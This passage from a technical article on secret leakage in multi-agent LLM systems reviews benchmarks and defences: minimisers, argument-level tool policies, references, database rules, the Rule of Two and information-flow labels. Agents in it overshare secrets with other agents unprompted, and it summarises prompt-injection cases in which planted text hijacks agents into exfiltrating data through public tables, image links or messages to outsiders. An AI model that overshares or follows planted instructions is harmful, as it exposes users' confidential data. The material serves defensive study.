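A filter on the final output doesn't remove the copies in messages and memory. In a separate test without attacks, an output filter cut leaks in final outputs from 48 percent to 1 percent, while the rate in messages and memory stayed at 31 percent. Applying the same kind of filter to messages and memory cut leaks there from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. The share of tasks that succeeded also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly because the filter removed data that an agent needed. Before filtering, final outputs in this test leaked more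 often than messages and memory, the reverse of the main result. The team had chosen scenarios that would strain the defences, so the rates clearly depend a lot on the tasks.

Attacks had little effect on the main figures. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3 percent of traces in the half of scenarios without an attack, 70.6 percent with weak attacks, and 66.3 percent with strong ones. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the high overall rate partly to the attacks when they compare it with a smaller test, but their breakdown does not support this. The benchmark mostly measured ordinary oversharing, so a builder can find most such copies by running normal tasks.

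### Does it count as a leak if the data stays inside?

One objection is that all of this data may have stayed inside the system. If a hospital's scheduling agent sends a diagnosis to another of the hospital's agents, no one outside the hospital has read it, and many people would not call that a leak.

El Yagoubi and colleagues largely accept the point. They distinguish between (1) breaking a policy of sharing only what the task needs, (2) raising the risk of a later breach, and (3) a breach in which data reaches someone unauthorised. Their benchmark measures how often agents break the policy. Breaking it may violate laws that require companies to minimise their use of personal data, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Where no such law applies, they say, an organisation that fully trusts its agents and secures its logs may decide to accept such violations of the policy.

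The 68.8 percent figure is therefore better read as the chance that a second agent gets a secret it doesn't need, not as the chance of losing the secret. It still matters in a system where any part may be hijacked, because a hijacked agent can send out whatever is in its context window.

The comparison between one agent and two is less useful. The single agent had the same vault in its context window but no other agent to message, so the comparison counts only leaks in its final output. It leaves out tool calls and logs, which single agents also produce. The paper is also inconsistent about internal messages. Its formal definition exempts the fields that a task needs, but its list of terms treats all vault data in those messages as unauthorised. If the counts followed the stricter definition, some of the 68.8 percent would be data that the second agent needed for its task.

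All five models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Messages leaked in 28.1 percent of traces with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2 percent with Mistral Large, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model, old or new.

### Agents that the design adds

Ogundoyin and Ikram note that AgentLeak's definition also leaves out who receives the data. Their own measurement, from October 2026, tracks recipients. They ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios in six arrangements: the original two agents, a star of seven agents around a coordinator, a two-level hierarchy of seven, and groups of four, seven and ten agents that could all write to one another. The permissions stayed the same, so every agent beyond the original two was unauthorised.

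The share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure in any channel hardly changed, staying between 60.6 and 62.8 percent. What changed was how often the data reached an added agent:

| Arrangement | Scenarios in which an added agent received the data |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0% |
| Star of seven | 34.4–38.6% |
| Four, seven or ten agents, all connected | 43.1–47.8% |
| Hierarchy of seven | 49.9–52.2% |

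The ranges cover runs with and without attacks. The zero follows by definition, because the two-agent system has no added agents. Without attacks, the rate was similar in the connected group of four (45.6 percent) and the group of ten (44.7 percent).

These figures come from one model, Qwen3-32B, and one framework, LangGraph, which is the software that connects the agents and passes data between them. In the larger arrangements, the rate was between 57.1 and 65.8 percent with GPT-5-mini and between 9.3 and 11.5 percent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. With Qwen3-32B on AutoGen, another framework, the connected groups were worse than the hierarchy. No single arrangement was the most dangerous in every case, but every larger one exposed the data to additional agents with every model tested.

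Gemini 3.7 Flash also forwarded some kinds of data to added agents much more often than others. It forwarded salaries, account numbers and similar fields in at most 3.7 percent of cases, confidential strategy in 27.6 percent, and internal notes in 36.4 percent. A test that uses only an invented sales figure may therefore find no leak, even if an explanation of the bad quarter would spread through the whole system, so the test data should include secrets written as ordinary prose.

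The choice of framework made the largest difference. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios and the same model on eight frameworks, each with its own way of coordinating agents. Leak rates ranged from 0.29 percent with Google ADK to 43.38 percent with AutoGen, about 150 times as high. Four frameworks leaked at rates above 20 percent, and the other four leaked at similar rates below 1 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues had tested four frameworks, found similar rates in all of them, and concluded that the problem was systemic. Their test included CrewAI and LangChain, which are in Ogundoyin and Ikram's high group, but none of the four frameworks in the low group.

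Part of the reason may be how a framework passes data along. In the hierarchy, some added agents could receive the data only through an intermediary. With AutoGen, where agents pass information on in messages, the leak rate was 34.0 percent when at least one added agent was in direct contact with the source and 2.8 percent when all of them needed an intermediary. With LangGraph, where agents work from a shared record, the rates were 55.9 and 60.3 percent, respectively. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this explanation plausible but not proven. The comparison also does not measure how many tasks succeeded, and a low leak rate is no use if the agents fail to share what the task requires.

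They also looked for secrets that nobody had passed on but that two agents could work out by pooling what they knew, and confirmed no such case among 172,949 pairs of agents' views. In these scenarios, the danger came from copies. This is somewhat reassuring for a builder who has tracked down every copy, but less so for a company whose secrets can be calculated from published figures.

### From a list of holders to a risk

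Once the list exists, the builder can give each holder i a risk pᵢ, the probability that the secret gets out through it before publication day. If every holder has a complete copy, one failure is enough. The total risk P then lies between two limits:

largest pᵢ ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The total cannot be smaller than the risk from any one holder. It cannot be larger than the sum, because the sum counts a case twice if two holders fail in it. Both limits hold whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the total is exactly

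P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where each bracket is the chance that one holder keeps the secret. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, use the same formula for the chance that at least one later agent in a chain repeats a secret.

The table works this out for five of the assistant's holders, with invented risks.

| Holder | Risk at the start | Four smaller risks halved | Worst holder removed |
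|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Memory store | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Log | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Mail agent | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Web research agent | 10% | 10% | – |
| Total, if independent | 13.2% | 11.6% | 3.6% |

Halving the risk at the other four holders lowers the total risk by 1.6 percentage points. Keeping the sales total away from the web research agent lowers it by 9.6 points, and in the example this only requires leaving a sentence of background out of an instruction. If the agent did need the sales total, halving its risk alone would reduce the total risk to 8.4 percent, which is still lower than halving the risk at the other four would achieve. As long as the agent holds a copy with a 10 percent risk, reducing the risk at other holders can't bring the total risk below 10 percent.

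When the risks are small, lowering any holder's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by nearly one point. The worst holder offers the largest possible reduction because it has the most risk to remove.

However, removing a copy removes only the risks that depend on it. A hijacked web research agent without a copy can still start the longer attack through the orchestrator, and that attack counts towards the mail agent's risk. After each change, the builder has to recheck the estimates for the remaining holders.

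Nobody can measure such risks precisely, but it helps to split each one into the chance that a holder gets a copy and the chance that the copy then leaks. Tests like AgentLeak estimate the first, and attacks like those in OMNI-LEAK help to estimate the second. If a holder keeps what it receives, its chance of having a copy grows quickly with use. For example, if an agent mentions the sales total in two out of three requests, the requests are independent, and a log stores them all, the chance that the log contains the total after five requests is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or 99.6 percent, so such a log should count as a holder from the start.

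Ranking the risks is usually easier than estimating their size, and the ranking is often enough to decide what to do first. The upper and lower limits on the total also show when a more precise estimate wouldn't change that decision. In the first column, the total is between 10 and 13.6 percent however the failures are related, and the web research agent is the first thing to fix anywhere in that range.

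### Holders that fail together

Agents that run on the same model probably don't leak secrets independently, because an injection that works on one may work on all of them. Suppose five agents each have a copy of a secret and a 2 percent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 9.6 percent if they fail independently, but only 2 percent if they always fail together.

Correlation therefore lowers the total risk for complete copies, as long as the individual risks are right. But a shared model also makes it more likely that all the estimates are wrong at once. If an attacker finds a new wording that the model follows half the time, the 2 percent estimate is out of date for every agent that reads text from outside. A system that holds several secrets may also lose them all on the same day.

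Using different models for different agents does not reliably protect a secret, because each additional model that holds a copy gives the attacker another model to attack. In OMNI-LEAK, a system with a resistant orchestrator and weaker subagents leaked almost as often as one built entirely from the weaker model.

One failure can also cause another. The web research agent's report could hijack the orchestrator, so the estimate of the orchestrator's risk has to include that possibility, even if no outsider can write to the orchestrator directly. Tapwal and colleagues describe a similar effect without hijacking, in which an agent that repeats a secret puts it in front of later agents, making them more likely to repeat it too.

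### When several holders have to fail

Some designs force an attacker to compromise more than one holder to learn a secret. In secret sharing, a program splits the secret into pieces, called shares, so that nobody learns anything from too few of them. If the secret is the sales total, 417 in units of 100,000 euros, the program draws a random number between 0 and 999, say 862, and gives it to one holder. It gives the other holder 555, because 862 + 555 = 1,417, and dropping the thousands digit leaves 417. Someone who sees only 555 learns nothing about the total, since every value from 0 to 999 is as likely as it was before.

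If the two holders have risks of 2 and 10 percent, the chance of losing the secret is as follows.

| | Failures independent | Failures coincide as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder has a complete copy | 11.8% | 10% |
| Each holder has one share | 0.2% | 2% |

Correlation lowers the risk for complete copies but raises it for shares, in this example by a factor of ten. A builder who relies on shares therefore has to check whether one injection can compromise both holders. It helps to store the shares in components that fail for different reasons, such as a database with its own permissions and a key store that no language model can read.

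Adi Shamir published a more general scheme in 1979, in which any k of n shares recover the secret and fewer than k reveal nothing. If three holders each have one share, any two shares are enough, and each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that the secret is exposed is 2.8 percent. It would be 27.1 percent if each holder had a complete copy. This two-of-three arrangement also tolerates the loss of one share, which the two-holder version does not.

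Secret sharing suits secrets that mostly sit in storage, such as a password or the assistant's note for next quarter. An agent cannot compare a single share, such as 555, with a competitor's revenue, so some part of the system has to reconstruct the total, and that part then becomes an ordinary holder of the secret. Splitting the secret also achieves little if the orchestrator can ask for both shares, since an attacker would only need to hijack the orchestrator.

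### Whether early leaks count for more

The calculations so far treat a leak as all or nothing, but an agent can also reveal part of a secret. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much X reveals about Y on average. It is zero if X and Y are independent, and one bit if Y is the result of a fair coin toss and X reveals it completely.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use this measure to analyse agents that work one after another. Agent i receives the previous agent's output Oᵢ₋₁, some public input, and a secret of its own, Sᵢ. It then produces the output Oᵢ. Suppose that its output reveals at most εᵢ about its own secret, so that I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ, and that the secrets are independent of one another. Under these and some further assumptions about how information passes down the line, they prove that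 the final output satisfies

I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + 2εₙ₋₁ + εₙ.

The bound therefore multiplies agent i's leak by 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where n is the number of agents. With four agents, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If each agent leaks at most 0.1 bits, the final output can reveal at most 1.5 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leaks grow as they pass down the line and that the earliest agents need the strongest protection.

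An upper bound doesn't show that the amplification happens, and a much tighter bound is available here. It follows from the data-processing inequality, the standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source. If an agent knows about earlier secrets only from the previous agent's output, its own output cannot reveal more about them than that output did.

Assume that the secrets, the public inputs and the agents' random choices are all independent. What the final output reveals then splits into two parts:

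I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) = I(Oₙ; Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ).

The bar means "for someone who already knows Sₙ". The term I(Oₙ; Sₙ) is the last agent's leak about its own secret, which is at most εₙ. By the data-processing inequality, the other term is no larger than what the previous output reveals about the earlier secrets, I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁). (Knowing Sₙ makes no difference there, because Sₙ is independent of everything that happened earlier.) That is the original quantity again, for a line that is one agent shorter. Repeating the argument back to the first agent gives

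I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Every leak now counts once, and the four agents together can reveal at most 0.4 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri get larger weights because they split the total starting from the first secret instead of the last. Each agent's term then includes an allowance for everything upstream, and these allowances double at each step. Their proof uses the same inequality and independence assumption, so the smaller limit here doesn't depend on stronger assumptions.

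Neither bound applies if a public input is related to what an earlier agent did. Suppose the first agent passes on only the share 555, and a later agent finds the other share, 862, on a web page. The first share reveals nothing by itself, so the first agent's measured leak is zero, yet the later agent can output the sales total. A growth rate can combine with an old press release in the same way. Limits on each agent separately cannot rule this out, so Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's broader conclusion is right here that builders have to consider privacy for the system as a whole.

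The experiments used lines of two to five small open models trained on medical and financial questions. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and medical questions, the average estimated leak per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. The paper presents this rise as the amplification its theorem predicts, but the theorem takes each agent's leak as given and limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets together. A rise in the average leak per agent is a different finding and would fit either bound. The longer lines also contained agents with other jobs, such as rewriting text and checking compliance, so length was not the only difference.

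The experiments are better evidence for a remedy. When training penalised each agent for revealing its own secret, the average leak with five agents fell from 1.05 to 0.14. Attempts to infer the secret from the agents' outputs then failed 70 percent of the time instead of 21 percent, while accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 87 to 81 percent. A company can use this method only if it trains its own models. The tests also used secrets such as numerical representations of private prompts, which are very different from a sales figure in a message.

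Early agents do deserve extra attention, but for a plainer reason than doubling: whatever they pass on can reach everyone after them.

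## Giving each agent and tool only what its task needs

Most of the copies made during the company assistant's run were unnecessary, and avoiding them would leave fewer that could leak. A builder can make six changes: send each subagent selected fields instead of the conversation, replace values with references, issue credentials that work for only one task, remove unused tools, set in advance where data may go, and run the parts in separate processes. Each change helps against only some attackers and makes the assistant less flexible or harder to build.

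### Sending fields instead of the whole conversation

The web research agent needs only the names of the two competitors and the quarter. If the orchestrator fills in a form with those fields instead of describing the task in its own words, the instruction has no place for the sales total. The same idea works for tools. To convert the total to dollars, the assistant can ask an outside service for only the exchange rate and do the multiplication itself.

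Giving each agent and tool only the fields its task needs protects against a malicious tool as well as a hijacked agent. But someone has to choose those fields, and requests vary too much for a fixed form to cover them all. A language model can choose them, though if it has already read hostile text, it may choose the fields the attacker wants.

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, avoided this problem by having one model choose the data before another model talks to the outsider. Their assistant holds a user's personal data and answers questions from third parties, such as a restaurant. An attacker who plays the restaurant can invent a situation in which sharing a medical record would be appropriate, and the model may believe it. The design has four steps:

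1. The user states the task, for example booking a table at a certain restaurant.
2. A model called the minimiser reads the task, the user's data and a general privacy instruction, and selects the fields that the task needs.
3. A second model receives only those fields and talks to the restaurant.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the request goes to the user, who can approve it.

The minimiser M computes U_min = M(t, U) from the task t and the user's data U. The second model A then answers an outsider's question q with A(q, t, U_min). Since q is not an input to M, the outsider's wording cannot change which fields A holds. An attack can extract at most U_min, unless the user approves more.

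The team tested this on invented users with up to 26 fields each. The outsider asked for one field at a time, and the attack added a made-up reason to share it. In the table, privacy is the share of private fields the assistant withheld, and utility is the share of needed fields it supplied. All figures are for runs under attack, on the easier part of the data.

| Model | Privacy, no minimiser | Privacy, with minimiser | Utility, no minimiser | Utility, with minimiser |
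|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 89.6% |

The minimiser lowered utility by 7 to 17 percentage points because it sometimes withheld a field that the task needed. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may recognise more of the invented stories as false. But the limit on what an attack can extract does not depend on the second model's judgement, so it would hold for a newer model too.

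The design depends on the minimiser choosing the right fields to share. Gemini Ultra also produced the labels that defined which fields were private, so its score partly measures agreement with its own labels. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave the assistant only a general area, such as "recommendations", instead of a specific task, average privacy fell from 96.8 to 68.6 percent even without an attack. A removed field can also be easy to guess from those that remain, as when an email address contains the user's name.

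In the company assistant, the software should decide which fields each subagent receives, based on the manager's request, before the web research agent reports back. After that report, the planted line may have hijacked the orchestrator.

### Passing a reference instead of the value

Some agents have to handle a secret but don't need to read it. The mail agent must send the sales total, but trusted code can insert it into the message. That code stores the total, gives the agents a reference such as `sales_q3`, and replaces the reference with the total just before the mail goes out. The agents' context windows, the log, and the requests to the company that hosts the models then contain only the reference. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends the same for passwords and access keys, which a credential manager can store and use outside the context window.

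The code that replaces the reference with the real value also has to check where the value is going. Otherwise, a hijacked mail agent could write `sales_q3` in a message to the attacker, and the code would fill in the total. With this check, references protect the total even when the attacker has hijacked every agent that handles them. They don't protect it from a compromised tool that needs the real value, or from an attacker who controls the code that fills it in.

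The drawback is that agents cannot reason about a number they can't see. Ordinary code can calculate how far the total is above or below a competitor's, but the mail agent won't notice if the figure is in thousands instead of millions. If the director wants a written commentary, some agent has to read the total.

### Credentials for one task

In the ServiceNow and OMNI-LEAK attacks, agents had all the user's permissions. OpenAI describes a system that gives agents narrower permissions. When a user starts a task, the system creates a token tied to that user, the running agent and the purpose of the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one action, and the resource checks the credential.

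In OMNI-LEAK, limiting the SQL agent's access to what each task needed could have stopped the theft. For a question about departments, the system would have issued a credential for the public table only, so the agent could not have read the social security numbers even for a privileged user. The system would have had to set the credential's scope before the agent read the poisoned field.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* notes that delegation can widen authority when a subagent has different tools or memory from its caller, so it narrows tools, budget and memory at each handoff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents also tend to assume someone has approved the requests they receive. A subagent's credential should therefore allow only actions that the user may take and the subtask needs, and the system should check both limits at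 every handoff.

Short-lived credentials limited to one task restrict what else a hijacked agent can fetch, and a stolen one soon expires. They don't protect the data that the task needs. The company also has to run a service that issues them and decide on a scope for each kind of task. It still needs a way to cancel access before the credentials expire, since a token already issued to another service may remain valid after the task stops.

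### Removing tools and restricting their use

The database agent never needs the mailer, so the builder can remove it. The mail agent does need it, and a rule about whole tools cannot distinguish a message to the director from one to a stranger. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a system they revised in May 2026, check the arguments of every tool call as well. For the manager's request, the policy could look like this in simplified notation:

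```
allow run_query   when table == "sales_totals" and quarter == "2026-Q3"
allow web_search  when query in approved_queries
allow send_mail   when to == "finance_director"
```

Before each call, ordinary code looks up the rules for that tool, starting with any that forbid calls. If no rule allows the call, the code blocks it and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way to finish the task. No language model takes part in this check, so persuasive text cannot influence it.

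A language model does write the policy, at first from the user's request alone. Some needs emerge only later, as when a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email and the email turns out to involve the messaging service Slack. The model can then propose a new policy P′ in place of the current policy P. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold, compares the two policies:

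- If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows nothing new, and the system adopts it automatically.
- Otherwise, the new policy needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions.

Hostile text may fool the model that writes the policy, but it cannot add a permission without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with gpt-4o on two benchmarks of agents that read planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. When a model instead selected whole tools in advance, without restricting their arguments, more attacks succeeded and the agents completed fewer tasks than with Progent.

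In the main tests, the system approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack success rates therefore mostly show that gpt-4o wrote good policies, and they provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. A policy based on the request alone, with no later updates, allowed 2.5 percent of AgentDojo attacks. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so reviewing them may be manageable.

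*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct and complete policies, and for checking tool calls but not text outputs. Unchecked text matters in a multi-agent system because one agent's output is another's input. Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six subagents, using one policy for the whole group, and stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that had succeeded without it. A shared policy controls how data leaves the group but not how it spreads inside. They suggest separate policies for subagents that serve different users or have very different permissions.

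Leaving such checks to a language model is riskier. *AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) ranked agents and memory by permission level and used a model to judge some of the messages. Against one kind of attack, the system succeeded 81 percent of the time after 5 turns of conversation but only 55 percent after 50.

### Fixing destinations and separating processes

The rule that mail may go only to the finance director is the most useful defence against a hijacked agent that already has the total. A builder has to put similar limits on every other way data can leave the system, including the less obvious ones. In OMNI-LEAK, claude-sonnet-4 never emailed the numbers to the attacker but did copy them into a public table. Even a message to the director can leak the total if it contains an image whose web address includes it, because her mail program may request that address when she opens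 the message. The assistant should therefore send plain text without outside links.

Web research is harder to restrict, since nobody knows in advance which pages will be useful. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests letting an agent open only addresses that a trusted source has returned, so that a hijacked agent cannot leak a secret by writing it into an address it composes. Limiting agents to fixed destinations is less convenient, because someone has to approve each new one, and it offers no protection if a malicious tool is on the approved list.

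All these restrictions fail if an agent can get around the code that enforces them. An agent that can run programs might open its own network connection or read another agent's files. OpenAI warns that the software that coordinates an agent does not necessarily isolate it. A builder can run each agent in a separate container or virtual machine, with its own files, credentials and network rules. This contains both a hijacked agent that runs code and a malicious tool installed on the company's machines. Separating agents this way takes more computing resources and makes sharing files harder, and it has no effect on a tool that runs on the attacker's server.

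### Rules inside the database

A database agent writes its own queries, so its builder cannot list them all in advance. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, have the database enforce the agent's limits instead. Their system, FlowGuard, applies rules about which rows may contribute to a result. One example rule lets a public user see a statistic only if at least three people contributed to it. An ordinary access list cannot express this rule, because whether the user may see the result depends on how the query combines the rows.

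FlowGuard enforces the rule by rewriting the query so that it counts the contributors while calculating each group and drops any group with too few. Another rule drops results that contain text nobody has checked. In OMNI-LEAK, that rule would have stopped the poisoned department name from reaching the SQL agent, provided the company had marked the text as unchecked.

On a subset of standard test queries, FlowGuard added almost no time in most cases, while methods that record the origin of every row had at least ten times the overhead. FlowGuard is early work from December 2025, and it handles only one query at a time. An agent could ask for total sales to all ten customers in a region and then for total sales to nine of them. Both results pass the rule about three contributors, but subtracting one from the other reveals how much the tenth customer bought. Summers and colleagues list both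 query sequences and flows through other tools as open problems.

The rule about three contributors would not protect the company's secret, since thousands of sales contribute to the quarterly total. The company would need a different rule, such as one allowing rows from an unpublished quarter to contribute only to results for a finance task. That rule would still work if an attacker hijacked the database agent, but not if the attacker controlled the database. Whoever writes it must understand what someone could learn from each table.

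### The Rule of Two, and agents that talk to each other

Meta builds on Willison's warning about three dangerous capabilities. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change something or communicate externally.

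An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval, unless it starts a new session with an empty context window. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and acknowledges that users may approve warnings blindly.

Dividing the properties among several agents does not make a system safe if the agents can message one another. If the SQL agent in OMNI-LEAK could only read the database, it would have [A] and [B], and the notification agent would have [C]. Each agent would stay within the limit, but the email attack would still work.

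*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a system of agents is itself "just a *bigger* agent", so the Rule of Two should apply to the whole group of agents that can message one another. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example needs three capabilities, and a check of each pair misses it. Checking pairs also misses violations of the Rule of Two, which permits every pair of properties and forbids only the full set.

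Splitting the properties does help if code restricts the messages. For instance, if the web research agent can return only two numbers, its report can't contain an instruction.

Software can also track the actions of the whole group. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes infrastructure that keeps a record, which no model can alter, of the types of action taken during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. The paper proves that this prevents the listed outcomes under three conditions: the list of forbidden combinations is complete, the rules stay fixed during the session, and the checks run one at a time. The last condition is easy to break when subagents work in parallel. If the software checks a database query and a web request at the same moment, it may allow both because neither is in the record yet.

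The manager's request needs web pages, the sales total and outgoing messages, so the group has all three properties. Changing the order of the work solves most of the problem. Meta allows an agent to use the internet first and then switch permanently to private data, with outside communication disabled. The company assistant can finish its web research before it queries the database. The orchestrator may still have hostile text in its context window when the query runs, but by then data can leave only by mail to the director. After the query, the assistant can't do more web research unless it starts a new session without the sales total.

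### The company assistant after the cuts

In the revised run, the software uses the manager's request to set the fields, permitted calls and destinations. The web research agent finds the competitors' figures and then loses web access. Next, the database agent runs its query with a credential for the quarter's total. Trusted code stores the result and returns a reference to it, then calculates the comparison and inserts it into a plain-text message to the director.

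| Holder | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Total | Reference | Trusted code stores the result |
| Orchestrator | Total | Reference | It only has to pass the result on |
| Web research agent | Total | Competitors' names, quarter | Selected fields |
| Search company | Total, in a query | Competitors' names, quarter | Approved queries |
| Mail agent | Total | Text with a gap for the comparison | Trusted code fills the gap |
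| Mail server | Total | Total | None, as the mail passes through it |
| Director's inbox | Total | Total | None, as the manager asked for this copy |
| Memory store | Total | Instructions for repeating the query | The note needs no figure |
| Log | Total | Reference | The agents' messages contain no figure |
| Trusted code | No copy | Total, until the mail leaves | New holder |

This change reduces the number of holders of the total from nine to three, one of them temporary. The company that hosts the models no longer receives the total either. The new holder is the trusted code, and an attacker who controls it can read the total and send it anywhere. That code should therefore be small and should never treat outside text as an instruction.

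### When the part that needs the secret misuses it

Suppose the director wants a commentary on the figures, so the mail agent has to read the total. The manager also wants the company's bank to know when the accounts will arrive. The mail agent now has the total and permission to write to both the director and the bank. An attacker who hijacks the agent can make it put the total in the message to the bank without breaking any rule about tools or recipients.

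Shi and colleagues place attacks of this kind, which use only the privileges the task needs, outside Progent's scope. In an OpenAI example with no attacker, an agent that pays invoices renews a lapsing software subscription. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised a new contract. A person who approves each message could catch the one to the bank, but only by reading the text as well as the address.

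The same limit applies to tools. A payroll service needs salary data to do its work, so least privilege can only reduce how many salaries it receives.

The system needs information-flow control to stop the message to the bank, with a rule that the total may go to the director but not to the bank, whichever agent sends it.

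## Labelling data and checking every action

To keep the sales total out of the mail agent's message to the bank, software outside the agent has to know whether the message may contain the total and who will read it. Labels on the data make this possible. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about prototypes for several products, describes the method in three steps:

1. Label every piece of data when it enters the system. The confidentiality label shows who may read it, and the integrity label shows whether an attacker could have influenced it.
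2. Combine the labels whenever the system combines data. Only people who could read every source may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any source was.
3. Compare the labels with a policy before each tool call. Ordinary code then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

One can see which variables a calculation uses in an ordinary program, but nobody can reliably see which parts of the context window a language model used. The software therefore gives everything the model writes the combined label of the whole window.

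### A reply that only Alex may read

In Microsoft's example, an agent handles Alex's unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has also written to Alex, and he is curious about the sales but not yet allowed to know them. The agent reads both emails and then writes to Marco. The label on its reply lists the people who could read both sources:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

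Marco is not in this set, so the software does not let the agent send the reply on its own. Nobody attacked the agent here, and it might have included the numbers because they seemed helpful. If Priya had copied Marco in, her email would have been labelled {Alex, Priya, Marco} and the reply {Alex, Marco}, so the agent could have sent the reply.

In general, an agent may send data with a set of permitted readers S to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S. Integrity labels can also be sets, listing everyone who might have written part of the data. These sets grow when the system combines data, because the result may contain text from any of the writers.

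### The company assistant with labels

A message between agents has the label of the sender's context window, and the receiver combines that label with its own. Suppose only the manager and the director may read the sales total, and the assistant does its web research before it queries the database. The table shows the combined label at each step.

| Step | Who may read the data | Integrity | Check |
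|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's request arrives | Everyone | Trusted | – |
| The web research agent searches for the competitors' figures | Everyone | Trusted | Allowed, since outsiders may see the query |
| Web pages arrive | Everyone | Untrusted | – |
| The database agent runs its query | Everyone | Untrusted | Allowed, since the query changes nothing and stays inside the company |
| The sales total arrives | Manager, director | Untrusted | – |
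| The mail agent writes to the director | Manager, director | Untrusted | Allowed |
| The mail agent writes to the bank | Manager, director | Untrusted | Blocked |
| The mail agent obeys a planted line and writes to a stranger | Manager, director | Untrusted | Blocked |

The last two results don't depend on the wording of the message or on whether a model recognised the hostile text. If the orchestrator had fetched the total first, its message to the web research agent would have had the narrower label. The software would then have blocked the search for firms "with sales near 41.7 million", but it would also have blocked every other web search.

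The labels block legitimate work too. They stop the bank's message even if it contains only a date, because the mail agent has the total in its context window. The company might also want to accept mail only from a trusted context, so that an attacker cannot compose messages to the director. In that case, the assistant could not send the comparison after reading a web page.

### FIDES and its planner

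*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that uses labels but avoids some of these problems. Its central component, the planner, is ordinary code that stores the conversation and receives one new message at a time. After each message, the planner chooses whether to query the language model, call a tool, or finish with a reply. A loop around the planner carries out the chosen action and returns the result. Every tool call goes through this loop, so the loop can check them all.

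Each label in FIDES has an integrity part and a confidentiality part. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted and either public or secret, which gives four combinations. Suppose the agent calls a tool f with n arguments. The result gets the label

ℓ(result) = ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) ⊔ ℓ(stored data that f may read),

where ⊔ is the join and ℓ(call) is the label on the decision to use the tool. Any stored data that the tool may change gets the same label. Before the call, the loop can apply two policies:

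- A consequential action, such as a payment, needs a trusted decision and trusted arguments.
- Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

The second policy protects the sales total but does not stop hijacking, so a hijacked mail agent could still send the director a false report. The first policy blocks actions that hostile text has influenced, but by itself it would let the agent release a secret whenever the context was trusted.

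FIDES checks each part of a tool result before the model sees it. If a part's label is more restrictive than the conversation's label, the planner stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see an email's date but see `#read_emails_0.subject` in place of its subject. When the model uses this name in a tool call, the planner inserts the value and its label. A policy can then require a trusted recipient while still accepting an untrusted message body.

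In the company assistant, FIDES could put the sales total in a variable as soon as the database returned it. The orchestrator's context would stay public, so web searches would still be possible. This resembles the references in the last section, except that the labels determine which values FIDES hides.

Sometimes the planner's model needs information from a variable. It can call the `inspect` tool, which puts the value into the conversation and makes the conversation's label more restrictive. Or it can call `query_llm`, which sends a question about the value to a separate model without tools and stores the answer in a new variable. The second method follows Willison's dual-model pattern.

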